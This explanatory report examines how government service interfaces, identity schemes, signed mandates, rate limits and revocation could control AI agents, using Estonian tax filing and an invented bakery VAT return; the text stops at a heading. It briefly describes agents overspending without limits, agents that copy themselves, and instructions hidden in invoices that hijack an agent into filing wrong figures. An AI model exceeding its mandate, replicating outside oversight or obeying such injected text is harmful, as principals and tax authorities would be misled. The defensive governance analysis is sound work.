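# Government Digital Service Interfaces as Control Points for AI Agents

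## What are government service interfaces, and why might they control AI agents?

Government digital services are the online systems through which people and companies file tax returns, register companies, prove who they are and claim benefits. Many offer both a website for people and an interface (API), a documented way for one program to send requests to another. Accounting software has used such interfaces for years. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks in other systems with little human involvement, have begun to use these services too. Only the state can enter a company in its register or accept a tax return, so a government might have some influence over how agents behave by deciding which software may connect, how much it may do and when to cut it off. The extent of that influence is an open question and depends a good deal on the details of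 each system.

### A tax payment in Estonia

In March 2026 Stefano Amorelli, a computer engineer, demonstrated an AI agent paying taxes through the Estonian Tax and Customs Board and a bank. The agent was Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Amorelli is a community leader for e-Residency, the Estonian programme that lets foreigners run companies online, according to its profile *Stefano Amorelli*.

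Amorelli's *Estonia AI Kit*, a public toolkit with no official connection to the Estonian state, offers two programs that cover these steps, with instructions for Claude Code on how to use them. One program logs in to the tax board, then lists and opens the monthly payroll-tax declarations that Estonian employers file. The other logs in to the bank LHV, reads accounts and makes payments. For both, the user first confirms their identity with Smart-ID, a phone app that Estonians use for banks and public services. The programs then "authenticate as you" for a session of about 30 minutes.

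The payment itself need not pass through a state system. According to the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Payment of taxes* page, people can pay in the board's online service, by card or through links to five banks, or they can send an ordinary bank transfer to the board's account. An agent that pays by transfer needs the bank to give it access, but does not need access to the tax board's service.

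In an earlier version of Amorelli's toolkit, the tax tool ran only on invented data because real access required authentication through X-Road, the layer over which the information systems of Estonian organisations exchange data. The later, working tool relies on a person's Smart-ID instead. The agent therefore reached the tax board through the login meant for people, and the board cannot tell from such a login that an AI model is choosing the commands.

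One engineer's experiment cannot show how common this is, and there are only rough indications of wider use. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini seek help in dealing with government. It also collects 84 possible cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which AI use may have increased submissions to a public service. Some German social courts, for example, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. In most of these cases, however, a language model writes the text and a person sends it, so there is no software connection for a government to cut. Australian officials do expect such connections. *Can you do my tax?* (Information Age, 2026) reports that they predict the public will use agents to reach key services, and that the country's tax office and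 benefits agency are preparing for this.

### Interfaces, agents and the people behind them

Programs run separately and cannot read each other's memory. An interface lets them exchange information. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an interface as a specification: if one program supplies information in a certain structure, it will receive information in a certain structure in return. A program might send a company's registration number in the agreed format and get back the company's name and address, or an error code if no such company exists. A web page can carry the same facts, but it presents them with menus, buttons and a layout meant for human readers, all of which its designer may change at any time. Interface owners also commonly issue each client program its own key, which lets them count, cap or stop one client's requests without affecting any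 other client's.

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer describes the available tools, and the format each one expects, in instructions that the user does not see. To use a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the values. The surrounding software reads this text, makes the call and returns the result to the model. The call is an ordinary request from one program to another, so the owner of the receiving system can have it refused regardless of the model's goal.

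Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an agent that a historian sends to buy rare books without setting a maximum price. The agent finds a copy that the seller's pricing software has driven up to $24 million and places the order. The seller's interface calls the card company's interface, which declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit, and the agent reports that it failed. No one had to understand or correct the model. Desai and Riedl conclude from cases like this that existing technical arrangements handle many of the worries about agents that exceed their authority. This conclusion is a little too optimistic, because the card company could stop the purchase using a limit it already had on file, and no such limit will stop an agent from filing a wrong but plausible tax return.

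The book order also had an effect outside the agent's own program, which computer scientists call a side effect. Filing a return or dissolving a company is a side effect with legal consequences for someone. The law of agency, which Desai and Riedl take as their starting point, calls that person the principal. A principal agrees that someone else may act on their behalf and under their control, in ways that change the principal's legal position. Here, the principal is the person or organisation for whom an AI agent acts, and the operator is the company or person that runs the agent software.

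The principal and the operator can be the same person, as when a user runs Amorelli's toolkit on his own computer to manage his own taxes, with Anthropic supplying the model. When a company hosts an assistant for the public, the company is the operator and each customer is a principal. A government that blocks the company stops every customer's agent, including those that did nothing wrong, while blocking a single customer leaves the other customers' agents running.

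### Data, legal acts and vouching

Government systems have three distinct functions: they release data, accept acts that have legal effect, and confirm facts such as a person's identity.

A government has little control over data once it is public. For example, the Estonian business register publishes its contents as files, refreshed daily, with personal identification numbers removed, and Amorelli's tool for searching it needs no login. Anyone may copy the files, and a copy works just as well for an agent that the register's operators would prefer not to serve. A tax board has more control over confidential data because it can refuse to release a declaration, but it cannot take the information back after releasing it.

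An act with legal effect cannot be copied in this way. A company exists because the registrar has entered it in the register, and listing the same name in a private database does not create one. The registrar can therefore set conditions for entry, and can often correct or remove the entry later. Refusals have real force for acts like these, and an agent's errors in them do the most damage to its principal.

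Vouching has wider effects because others rely on it. A bank relies on the state when it checks a state identity before opening an account, as does a supplier when it checks that a signature belongs to a company's director. If the state withdraws a credential (a key or certificate that proves a claim about its holder), services can refuse the holder, including services the state does not run, but only if they check the credential's current status.

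Estonian officials make a similar distinction from the service's side. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* project, which began in May 2026 with a budget of €1 million, is preparing rules for public services that deal with agents. It separates accessing information, performing actions, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission to retrieve information should not automatically include permission to act on it, and an agent authorized to do a task may still have to stop and get a human signature. In the current version of Amorelli's toolkit, the user's Smart-ID opens the whole session, so any finer division is up to the toolkit and its user.

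### What makes a system a control point

A control point, or chokepoint, is a system that many actors must pass through, so its owner can watch them or shut them out. The idea owes much to the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who wrote *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) to explain how some states came to exercise power through global economic networks that businesses had built for other reasons.

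Their account begins with how networks grow. New members tend to join where most others already are, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs, and a member has little reason to leave a hub unless the others do too. SWIFT, the service that carries payment instructions between banks, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks that founded it wanted something faster and safer than telex, but they also created a point from which a state could exert pressure.

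According to Farrell and Newman, a state with authority over such a hub gains two powers. Under the "panopticon effect", it can learn what others are doing from the information that passes through the hub. Under the "chokepoint effect", it can limit their use of the hub or penalise them for it. To use either power, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that are able and allowed to exploit it. European privacy law, for instance, makes it harder for European governments to exploit the information that passes through commercial networks. Such limits can persist because people at home fear that new powers will one day be used against them as well as against foreign adversaries.

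This theory only partly fits a tax system. The state owns the hub and the law obliges people to use it, so the state does not have to acquire jurisdiction over a hub that somebody else built. Watching is also routine, since tax authorities already read returns. Blocking fits less well, because Farrell and Newman write mainly about pressure on foreign banks and governments, whereas the users of a tax system are mostly the state's own residents, who have a legal duty to file and may face a penalty if they cannot. The fear that a state will turn these powers on its own people is a side constraint in their theory but central here.

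### From payments to public services

Peter Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* applied this thinking to AI agents in September 2025. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England and was writing on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff express their own views. He begins with the advanced chips needed to train large models. Governments can regulate training through these chips because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms supply them. But such controls apply to training, and a finished model can still become much more capable when someone connects it to new tools.

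Access to money is one such tool. An agent that can pay could hire people, buy computing power or advertise. Denton observes that whoever grants this access can also withdraw it, and calls the approach "reversible unhobbling". ("Unhobbling" is the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's word for improvements that come after training and need little extra computing.) He suggests measures including a register of wallets that agents control, caps on the value and number of their payments, and powers prepared in advance to deny service in dangerous situations. If the fears prove exaggerated, governments can relax the rules.

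Denton bases the case on three properties of financial infrastructure: it is concentrated, because a few institutions carry most of the traffic; detectable, because those institutions can see the transactions; and excludable, because they can refuse them. He does not ask for perfect enforcement, since rules against money laundering are also evaded but still create enough friction to be useful. Cryptocurrency offers a way around these controls, but most users eventually convert it into ordinary money through regulated firms. He also writes that losing access to payments could work as a "kill switch", since agents without it could not act at a meaningful scale. That seems too strong, because an agent that writes software or sends messages needs no wallet of its own as long as its operator pays the bills.

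For public services, the lack of a substitute is a fourth criterion alongside Denton's three. An owner who can refuse a request has little power if the applicant can get the same result elsewhere. For example, Farrell and Newman describe how Britain dominated the submarine cables that carried the world's telegrams before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. The four criteria give different results for a tax system, a company registry and an identity scheme.

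The tax system is concentrated almost by definition, because each tax has an authority that collects it. In Estonia nearly all filing is also digital. The European Commission's *Mind the Gap Report* (2025) puts the share of returns filed electronically at 98%, against an EU average of 75%. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board can see each filing and the identity used for it, but it cannot tell from a Smart-ID session whether the taxpayer or an agent was acting. It can certainly exclude users. According to its *For foreigners* page, a person who logs in for the first time with another EU country's digital identity must write to the board, with the number of an identity document, before staff enable the services. No other body can accept the return, but the taxpayer usually has another way to deliver it, such as the website, an accountant or, in many countries, paper. The board can therefore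 close a channel to an agent far more easily than it can keep the agent's work from arriving by another one, since an agent can prepare the whole return and leave the taxpayer to submit it.

A company registrar has a monopoly on new entries in its own country, sees every application and can reject it. But a founder refused in one country may be able to register in another, and countries compete for such customers. Amorelli's toolkit reports that Estonia has more than 120,000 e-residents, from over 170 countries, who can run an EU company without living there. A strict registrar may therefore lose the registrations it most wanted to examine, unless other countries apply similar checks or the business needs a company in that country.

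An identity scheme comes closest to a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense. Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* recounts that Estonia has had its electronic identity since 2002, and that people use it to vote, sign documents and reach their medical and tax records. Whoever can revoke such an identity can cut off access to many services at once. But while an agent uses its principal's identity, the state can block the agent at this point only by blocking the person, who then loses access to medical records as well as the tax account. The identity also has partial substitutes, because the tax board accepts several means of identification, some of them from other EU countries. To block only the agent, the state would need the scheme to give the agent a credential separate from its principal's, which is part of what Estonia now plans.

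### A lever, a record or a danger

The most ambitious proposals, including Denton's, treat access to these systems as a strong means of controlling agents in general. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes a register that ties every agent to an identified principal and allows no entry with ambiguous ownership. If an agent copies itself, the copy must be registered immediately, and the system does not pass on requests from unregistered copies. Participating services would admit only registered agents. The design is meant to deal with agents that multiply out of control and with individuals who pose as thousands of separate users. The paper describes the 2nd problem as "prevented by construction within the registered population", but an operator with bad intentions has every reason to stay outside that population. The register could then hurt such an operator only by making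 it unprofitable to run unregistered agents, which brings back the question of substitutes.

The Estonian government has a more modest aim. In its announcement of digital identities for agents, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), Prime Minister Kristen Michal says it must be clear who acts on whose behalf, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. A principal could allow an agent to view data but not file anything, or to prepare payments only below a set amount. This helps a service enforce the principal's limits and helps an investigator find the responsible person afterwards. The government does not claim that it would restrain agents that never use public services. Its aim is easier to defend because it can be achieved even if most harmful agents avoid those services.

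Others think the checks themselves can do harm. A system that records every step an agent takes for someone also records that person's dealings with the state in more detail than before. The checks can also exclude people who depend on an agent because they cannot manage the forms. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most surges of AI-written submissions, but warn that the quickest remedies, such as fees, often make services less accessible to the public. The Estonian Information System Authority, by contrast, warns that if the state builds no trust layer of its own, public services may come to depend on foreign proprietary ones.

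Governments may not need to build much of this infrastructure themselves. In July 2025 Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argued in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private firms will supply most of the systems that make agents useful and safe. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers will offer limited permissions, spending caps and ways to undo mistakes. Websites want useful agents as customers and malicious ones kept away, so they will pay for tools that tell them apart. Firms have less incentive to address risks spread across many buyers, such as one attack that hijacks many firms' agents at once, and Chan thinks the case for government involvement is stronger there. Still, of the gaps he identifies, he finds that only access to the systems that verify official identities clearly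 requires government. He recommends that governments monitor the rest for now. He adds that they may lack the technical skill to build such infrastructure, and that users may avoid it for fear of surveillance or censorship.

Chan's argument about who should write the protocols is persuasive, but a tax board still has its own decision to make. Agents are already entering its system, so it is in the same position as the websites Chan describes, except that it has no competitors and cannot permanently turn its customers away. It may well buy the tools from a private firm, but it must still decide which agents to admit and on what terms. A Smart-ID login shows only whose account is open, so the board also needs some form of know-your-agent check to establish who runs an agent, whom it acts for and what it has been allowed to do.

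## How can a service check which agent is calling and who sent it?

The parts of a know-your-agent check rely on different evidence. A digital signature helps to show who runs the agent. A mandate, which is a machine-readable grant of authority, can show whom the agent serves and what it may do. A service might also want assurance that the agent is safe, meaning that it will do the permitted job correctly and resist attempts to mislead it. No check that a service can now run on a request establishes this.

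Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that public services make three checks on every consequential request (*Know Your Agent*, August 2026). The service checks the operator's digital signature, and checks that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force. It then applies its own limits, such as a cap, or a fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible. If the request passes all three checks, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt; otherwise it refuses and gives a reason.

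When an agent uses a person's ordinary login, as Amorelli's did, the service can rely only on its own limits. Loosemore cites early payment schemes as a sign that signed instructions can work, but does not yet know whether they will work for benefits, health or housing. A tax return suits this approach because it has a fixed form, a period and an amount, all of which a program can compare with a permission.

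### Signing a VAT return

Suppose a small bakery uses an agent operated by an accounting-software company to file its VAT return for July to September 2026. The bakery charged customers €12,000 in VAT and paid suppliers €5,000 in VAT, so it owes the tax authority €7,000. The bakery and the authority's interface for agents are invented, but the parts of the check come from existing standards and proposals.

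The operator enrolled with the authority beforehand. It supplied its company number and the web address where it publishes its public keys, and the authority's staff confirmed that both belonged to the same company. Each public key has a matching private key, which the operator keeps secret. Software uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message. If someone has changed the message, the check fails.

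A proposal known as Web Bot Auth applies this to ordinary web requests. It is under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how the agent's software adds three items to each request. One is the web address of the operator's public keys. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's start and end times, and a fingerprint of the key. The third is the signature itself. When the bakery's return arrives, the authority's system works through four steps:

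1. It reads the web address in the request and fetches the operator's list of public keys, or uses a recent copy.
2. It finds the key on that list whose fingerprint matches the one in the request.
3. It uses this key to test the signature against the parts of the request that the signature covers.
4. It confirms that the signature has not expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.

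The second step is easy to get wrong. If the authority kept every key it had seen in one pool, a dishonest company could sign with its own key, put the accounting company's address in the request and pass the test. The accounting company could neither detect this nor stop it by changing its keys, because the authority would never check the accounting company's list.

In its minimal form, such a signature protects a tax return poorly because it has to cover the name of the receiving website, but not the form or the figures that the agent sends there. Anyone who captures one request can reuse its signature on a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major leave the contents out because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and because covering the contents would force every agent to hold back data it could otherwise stream. The tax authority should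 therefore require a signature that also covers the exact address of the filing service, the bakery's mandate and a digest of the return, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any figure changes. The authority can also ask for a one-time number so that nobody can submit the same signed return twice.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the operator's private key signed the message. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The draft is not designed to prevent this, since it is meant for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. The authority knows which company is behind an address because its staff checked at enrolment, and it would not accept a new address until they had checked again. The authority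 can therefore exclude an operator through its enrolment list, and signatures let it enforce that list on every request.

### Carrying the bakery's mandate

Much of the work on mandates for agents builds on a design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025). The design uses three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data attached to a program's requests. An ID token, the same kind used in everyday logins, identifies the person. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. A delegation token, signed by the person, links the other two and specifies what the agent may do, when that permission expires and, optionally, an address for audit records. The service checks that all three tokens match before it grants access.

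South and colleagues give a medical example of how a description of an agent's limits can help a service. A text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. It cannot process a specialist's video assessment, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received a description of this limit, it could have asked for a human review. The bakery's return faces a similar risk if the agent cannot read scanned invoices.

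The director of the bakery would probably give her instructions in ordinary language, such as "Do the VAT for the summer quarter, but don't claim a refund." South and colleagues propose that a language model translate such an instruction into structured rules, which the person then reviews and approves. They don't rely on the model to enforce the instruction, because it may misread an ambiguous phrase or follow contrary instructions hidden in a document. An ordinary program can enforce the structured rules even when someone has tricked the model. This works best for permissions over discrete things, such as one form for one quarter, because a broad instruction like "Keep my books in order" would be much harder to translate.

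The approval can use OAuth 2.1, a widely used framework for giving one program limited access to an account in another. The operator's software sends the director to the authority's own login page, so the agent never handles her login details. There she proves her identity, reads what the agent is asking to do and approves it. The authority's authorisation server then returns a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token.

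An ordinary access token may still make the agent look like the director. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, recommends tokens that identify the user and the agent separately. The agent can obtain one by token exchange: it presents its own credential together with the token from the director's approval, and the server returns a new token with both identities. A simplified token for the bakery might have these fields:

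| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Tax authority's authorisation server | Issuer of the token |
| `sub` | Bakery, with its company number | Principal |
| `approved_by` | Director, with her state digital identity | Person who granted the mandate |
| `act` | Accounting company's filing agent, no. 12 | Agent and operator |
| `aud` | VAT filing interface | The only service that should accept the token |
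| `authorization_details` | Submit one VAT return for July–September 2026; up to €10,000 payable; no refund claims | Scope |
| `mandate_end` | 31 October 2026 | Last day of the director's permission |
| `exp` | 20 October 2026, 15:00 | Expiry of this token |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the operator's public key | Ties the token to the operator's key |
| `jti` | Unique token number | Lets the authority log or withdraw the token |

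The tax authority's server signs the whole token, so raising the €10,000 cap would invalidate the signature. In South and colleagues' design, the principal signs the mandate instead, which helps when many unrelated services have to verify it. Having the authority sign is simpler here because it already runs the server and can look up the mandate's current status there.

The `cnf` field guards against token theft, because a thief would need the operator's private key as well as the token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, because they work for anyone who obtains them, and people often leave them in configuration files and logs. Token theft is a much older problem than AI agents, and NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September.

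### Comparing, confirming and logging

The agent submits the return at 14:20 on 20 October. The authority confirms its own signature on the token and then compares the request with each field. The return belongs to the bakery, the operator's key matches, the form and quarter are permitted, €7,000 is below the cap, and neither expiry date has passed. The authority would refuse the same agent if it tried to correct the previous quarter's return, claim a refund or change the bakery's bank account.

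The authority's own limits apply even when the mandate is valid. If the bakery's VAT bill had fallen by half since the last quarter, the authority might want the director to confirm the figure. South describes a protocol for this, client-initiated backchannel authentication (CIBA), which sends the question to the person's device while the agent waits or carries on with other work. If people get too many of these questions, they stop checking what they approve. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim blindly approves one. The director can cope with a prompt for each of the bakery's four returns a year, but would soon stop reading the prompts if the agent asked about every invoice.

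According to South, services currently often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own. Separate identities in the token let a service keep a better record. The authority's log entry for the bakery would contain the time, the company, the director who approved, the operator and agent, the token number, the digest of the return, and the decision with its reason. If the bakery later disputes the figures, the authority can use the digest to establish which version the agent submitted, and the entry to see which company to question. Following Loosemore's advice, the authority also sends the director a receipt so that she can see what the agent did and challenge it. The log need not include her conversation with the agent, which could reveal far more about the business than the return does.

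Older tax systems may have no place for most of these fields. South suggests a gateway that checks the detailed token, then forwards the request with the simple credential the old system accepts. This would let an authority add the check without rebuilding its tax system. The gateway would have to keep the log, though, because every agent would look the same to the old system.

### Company numbers and portable credentials

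The authority needs evidence about both companies in the example, the operator and the bakery. A company number identifies a company but doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone can look it up in the register and type it into a form. For the operator, the authority's enrolment check connects the number to a set of keys. For the bakery, the authority has to know that the woman who approved the mandate is allowed to represent the company. South and colleagues' design starts from a human user who delegates their own authority, so a company also needs a link to the person acting for it, and the company register is the natural place to find that link.

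Within one country, the tax authority can query the register directly. Foreign operators are harder to check because their home registers may use unfamiliar numbers and offer no connection. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies and other organisations, at least provides one numbering system across countries. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the code, among the organisations building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. The code is public, like a company number, so an operator still has to prove that it is entitled to use it.

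A verifiable credential can supply that proof. An issuer, such as a company register, signs a statement that a certain person is a director of a certain company. The holder keeps the statement in a digital wallet and presents it when needed. The recipient then checks the issuer's signature without going through a central login provider. Some wallets let the holder disclose only part of a credential, so the director could prove to a supplier that she may sign for the bakery without showing her date of birth.

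South and colleagues compare these credentials with OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth. The credentials are better for privacy and for use across many organisations, but OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing tokens, withdrawing them and restricting them to one service. South and colleagues expect combinations of the two to be the most practical. Selective disclosure helps little with the VAT return itself, because the authority has to know exactly whose return it is. Portable credentials would help most at enrolment, when the authority has to assess a company it has never dealt with.

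### When one agent passes work to another

So far the bakery has had one agent, whose operator deals directly with the authority. But the accounting company's agent might hand the return to another company's specialist tax agent to submit. The authority would then receive a signature from a company it may never have enrolled, along with a token for someone else.

Because the token is tied to the accounting company's key, the specialist cannot use it. The accounting company could lend out its private key, or the authority could issue tokens that work for any holder, but the log would then show the wrong company. Extra signatures do not solve the problem either. Web Bot Auth allows several on one request, and one may cover another. Meunier and Major caution that the covering signature is evidence only that the earlier one was present, and that it "does not express authorization, delegation,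 or consent". Company identifiers and verifiable credentials can establish who each participant is, but ordinary proof of identity does not show that one authorised the next.

The authority must be able to trace the chain back to the bakery. Each handover may narrow the permission (engineers call this "scope attenuation") but must not widen it. One way to do this is token exchange, in which the accounting company's agent asks the authority's server for a new token that identifies the specialist and permits nothing beyond the original mandate. The server must then recognise every company in the chain and handle another request at each handover. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits are faster because the holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. However, South points out that if the bakery cancels the original mandate, there is no clear way to revoke the tokens further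 down the chain.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for identifying agents, find that no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that a recipient can verify. They also point out that programs cannot reliably compare different companies' permissions without shared definitions. For example, a program cannot tell whether one company's "submit return" permission is narrower than another's "manage VAT". Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, add that in current systems agents rarely verify each other's authority cryptographically, and organisations rarely settle in advance who is accountable for the delegation chain.

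A tax authority can avoid part of this problem by accepting returns only from enrolled operators and holding each one responsible for any agents it uses. The accounting company would then have to collect the specialist's work and submit the return itself. The authority would know who was responsible for the return, but would have no record of which other companies had handled the bakery's accounts.

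### Where the standards stand

South concludes that OAuth 2.1 works well in simple cases, where one organisation controls the login system and the tools, and the user is present while the agent works. It falls short when an agent crosses between organisations, acts long after the user's approval or serves several people with different permissions. South also criticises a shortcut in the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting AI models to tools, that let any program register itself and receive credentials. This left many identifiers with no accountable person or company behind them. Enrolment avoids this problem but takes staff time. Operators may also face a different enrolment and token format in every country, and South warns of the same fragmentation among commercial identity systems.

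Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and rated the main standards by how well each meets agents' needs. They judge SPIFFE, which gives running programs short-lived credentials, to be ready for use, but only for identification. OAuth is partly adequate because it handles a single handover well but a chain of handovers badly. SAML, an older login standard, fails because it assumes that a person is using a browser. The EU's digital identity rules provide infrastructure for citizens rather than agents. No standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity, from enrolment to removal.

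Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. A VAT return requires less than that, since the bakery's case involves one known director, one enrolled operator and a single handover, which they say OAuth can manage. Poor practice is a more immediate obstacle. They cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents an independent identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A working group of the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a similar gap between the detailed controls that people and agents expect and what organisations have installed.

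The IETF's work on signatures is still a draft, so an authority that builds on it now may have to change its system later. A working-group version replaced Meunier and Major's own proposal after August 2026, and the September text expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a card on which an agent's operator can publish its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The card can help the tax authority contact an operator or notice unusual traffic, but the operator supplies the information, so the authority would have to confirm the parts it wanted to rely on.

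NIST is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper that left basic matters undecided. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks, for example, what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether its identity should last for one task or longer. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on the results. NIST's blog series on the subject reached design principles in October with Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists a draft project description as a future step. ("SI", for super intelligence, is NIST's new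 term for AI.)

The project will also leave out much of what a public service needs. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the concept paper, describes a demonstration for enterprise settings, where a company can decide which agents its staff use and how they log in. A tax authority, by contrast, has to deal with agents that taxpayers have chosen. NIST considers consumer-facing services the harder case because they have little control over the agent's identity. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but this work is still at an early stage.

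### A valid identity and a wrong return

Even finished standards would not settle whether an agent is safe. Suppose the bakery's agent mistakes €10,000 of the director's private spending for business purchases. At a VAT rate of 20%, it reclaims €2,000 too much, and the return shows €5,000 due instead of €7,000. The operator's signature is valid, the mandate covers the form and the quarter, and the amount is below the cap. The authority accepts the return and logs it correctly. Instructions hidden in an invoice could cause the same error.

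Loosemore writes that a service's checks protect it whether an agent behaves well or someone has hijacked it. That holds for actions outside the agent's mandate. A hijacked agent cannot redirect the bakery's refunds, for example, if its token permits only one return. But it can still put wrong figures in that return, unless the authority's own limits happen to catch them. A narrower mandate reduces the possible damage, but to rule out every wrong return, it would have to specify the correct figures in advance.

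Otsuka and colleagues say that present methods authenticate an agent's container, such as a token, a certificate or a running program, but not its content, which includes the model, its instructions and the purpose of its next action. One proposal they discuss would include a fingerprint of the model and its software in the agent's credential, so that any change to them would invalidate the credential. An authority could then confirm that the agent used a model that had passed a test. But the same model can respond differently to the same input, and the fingerprint would not change if a malicious invoice misled the model.

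Test results could still help the authority decide whom to enrol or which returns to examine first. A testing body might sign a credential stating that an agent had completed a thousand trial VAT returns with few errors, and the authority could verify that signature as easily as the operator's. This would tell the authority how reliable the agent had been under test conditions. But to find the bakery's missing €2,000, it would have to compare the return with the underlying invoices, just as it would if the director had filled in the form herself.

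## How do rate limits and revocation restrain an agent?

An agent that files one wrong return may file many more before anyone notices. A rate limit caps how many requests a client may send in a given time, and revocation withdraws a credential, mandate or licence before it expires. Together they determine how many wrong returns can follow the first, though neither prevents the first.

### The token-bucket rule

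Many services enforce rate limits with a rule called the token bucket. The service keeps a count of tokens for each client, up to a maximum of b. (These tokens are unrelated to the signed access tokens that carry a mandate.) Each request uses one token, and the service adds new ones at a steady rate r. If a client has no tokens left, the service refuses its requests until it adds another.

In any period of length t, a client can therefore make at most

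b + rt

requests, because it starts with no more than b tokens and the service adds no more than rt. Suppose a tax authority sets b at 20 filings and r at 10 an hour. A client that has been idle can file 20 returns at once and then one every six minutes. After seven hours it can have filed at most 20 + 10 × 7 = 90. The burst allowance b lets an accountant submit a morning's work in one go, while the refill rate r largely determines the total over a longer period.

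HM Land Registry, the land registry for England and Wales, describes its limits in similar terms. Its *REST Rate Limiting* policy allows a client an initial burst of requests, after which the client's allowance slowly refills. Each reply includes the number of requests the client has left and how long it must wait. A client that exceeds the limit receives error code 429, "Too Many Requests".

Companies House, the UK company registry, allows each application 600 requests in a fixed five-minute period, after which the allowance resets, according to its *Rate limiting* page. An application that saves its requests until just before the reset and then immediately uses its new allowance can send nearly 1,200 within a few seconds. A rolling period prevents this. *Web Service Rate Limits*, a US government page about Data.gov keys, gives the example of a client that reaches its hourly limit by making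 500 requests at 10:15 and another 500 at 10:25. It must then wait until 11:15, when the first 500 are an hour old.

### What published limits protect

Most published limits exist to keep servers available. Companies House sets its limit to maintain service quality and to protect client programs from "unexpected loops", in which a faulty program repeats the same request endlessly. The *Reference guide* from HMRC, the UK tax authority, mentions excessive use and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system with traffic until it fails. The US securities regulator limited automated searches of EDGAR, its database of company filings, so that they would not crowd out other users. The limit applies "regardless of the number of machines" sending the requests (SEC, 2021).

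India capped requests to UPI, its main digital payment system, after four outages in 18 days in March and April 2025, the longest lasting five hours, according to Outlook Money's *NPCI Tightens UPI API Rules From August 1 After Repeated Outages* (2025). The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, found that excessive balance and status checks were overwhelming the system. Some banks kept checking the status of old payments, although the rules already allowed only three status checks per payment, at least 90 seconds apart. From August 2025, NPCI capped ten kinds of request and required payment firms to confirm in writing that they enforced the caps. It also told banks to include the customer's balance in every payment confirmation, which removed one reason for checking it.

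The banks meant no harm, and a badly written agent could cause the same trouble by checking a benefit claim's status every few seconds.

The US General Services Administration (GSA) also set limits for organisations that collect public comments on proposed regulations and forward them to Regulations.gov. Its documentation specifies how fast they could post comments through its interface, which the agency disabled for outside groups in August 2025.

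| System | Published limit | What the limit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Companies House | 600 requests per five minutes | Application |
| HMRC | 3 requests per second | Application |
| SEC, EDGAR searches | 10 requests per second | User or application, across all its machines |
| HM Land Registry, document availability | 150 requests per minute | Business unit |
| HM Land Registry, owners' names | 6 requests per minute | Login account |
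| GSA, posting comments | 50 requests per minute and 500 per hour | Key |
| Outlook Money, on UPI balance checks | 50 per day | Customer, separately in each app |

These limits would do little to restrain an agent that files wrong returns. At HMRC's standard rate, one application can make 75,600 requests in seven hours, compared with 90 filings under the token-bucket example. At the Companies House rate, a program that makes one request per company can copy a million records in under six days. HM Land Registry's limit for owners' names is much lower, which may be because the data is sensitive, although the registry does not give a reason. To contain misuse, an authority needs a separate and far stricter limit on filings, based on how many a client could plausibly need.

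### Keys, operators, principals and acts

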